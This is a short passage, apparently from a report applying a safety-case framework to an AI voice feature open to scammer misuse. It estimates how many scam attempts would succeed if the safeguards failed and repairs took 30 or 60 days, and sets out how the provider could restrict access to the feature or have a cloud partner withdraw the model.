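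The provider also needs a deadline for repairs. Clymer and colleagues use one month in their example, which would be slightly too slow here. If both safeguards failed completely and the provider took 30 days to restore them, about 5.6 attempts would succeed that year. If it took 60 days, about 22 would succeed. The total rises sharply because scammers who start after the failure need 30 days to finish, and from then on about 16 succeed every month. To keep the total within five, the provider has about 26 days to notice and repair the failure. Clymer and colleagues sensibly recommend practising the response before release.

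If the provider can't repair the safeguards in time, it has to restrict access. On its own API, it could limit the voice feature to customers who have passed an identity check, or switch the feature off. On a partner's cloud it may need the partner's help, so its contract should require the partner to withdraw a model within days of a request.
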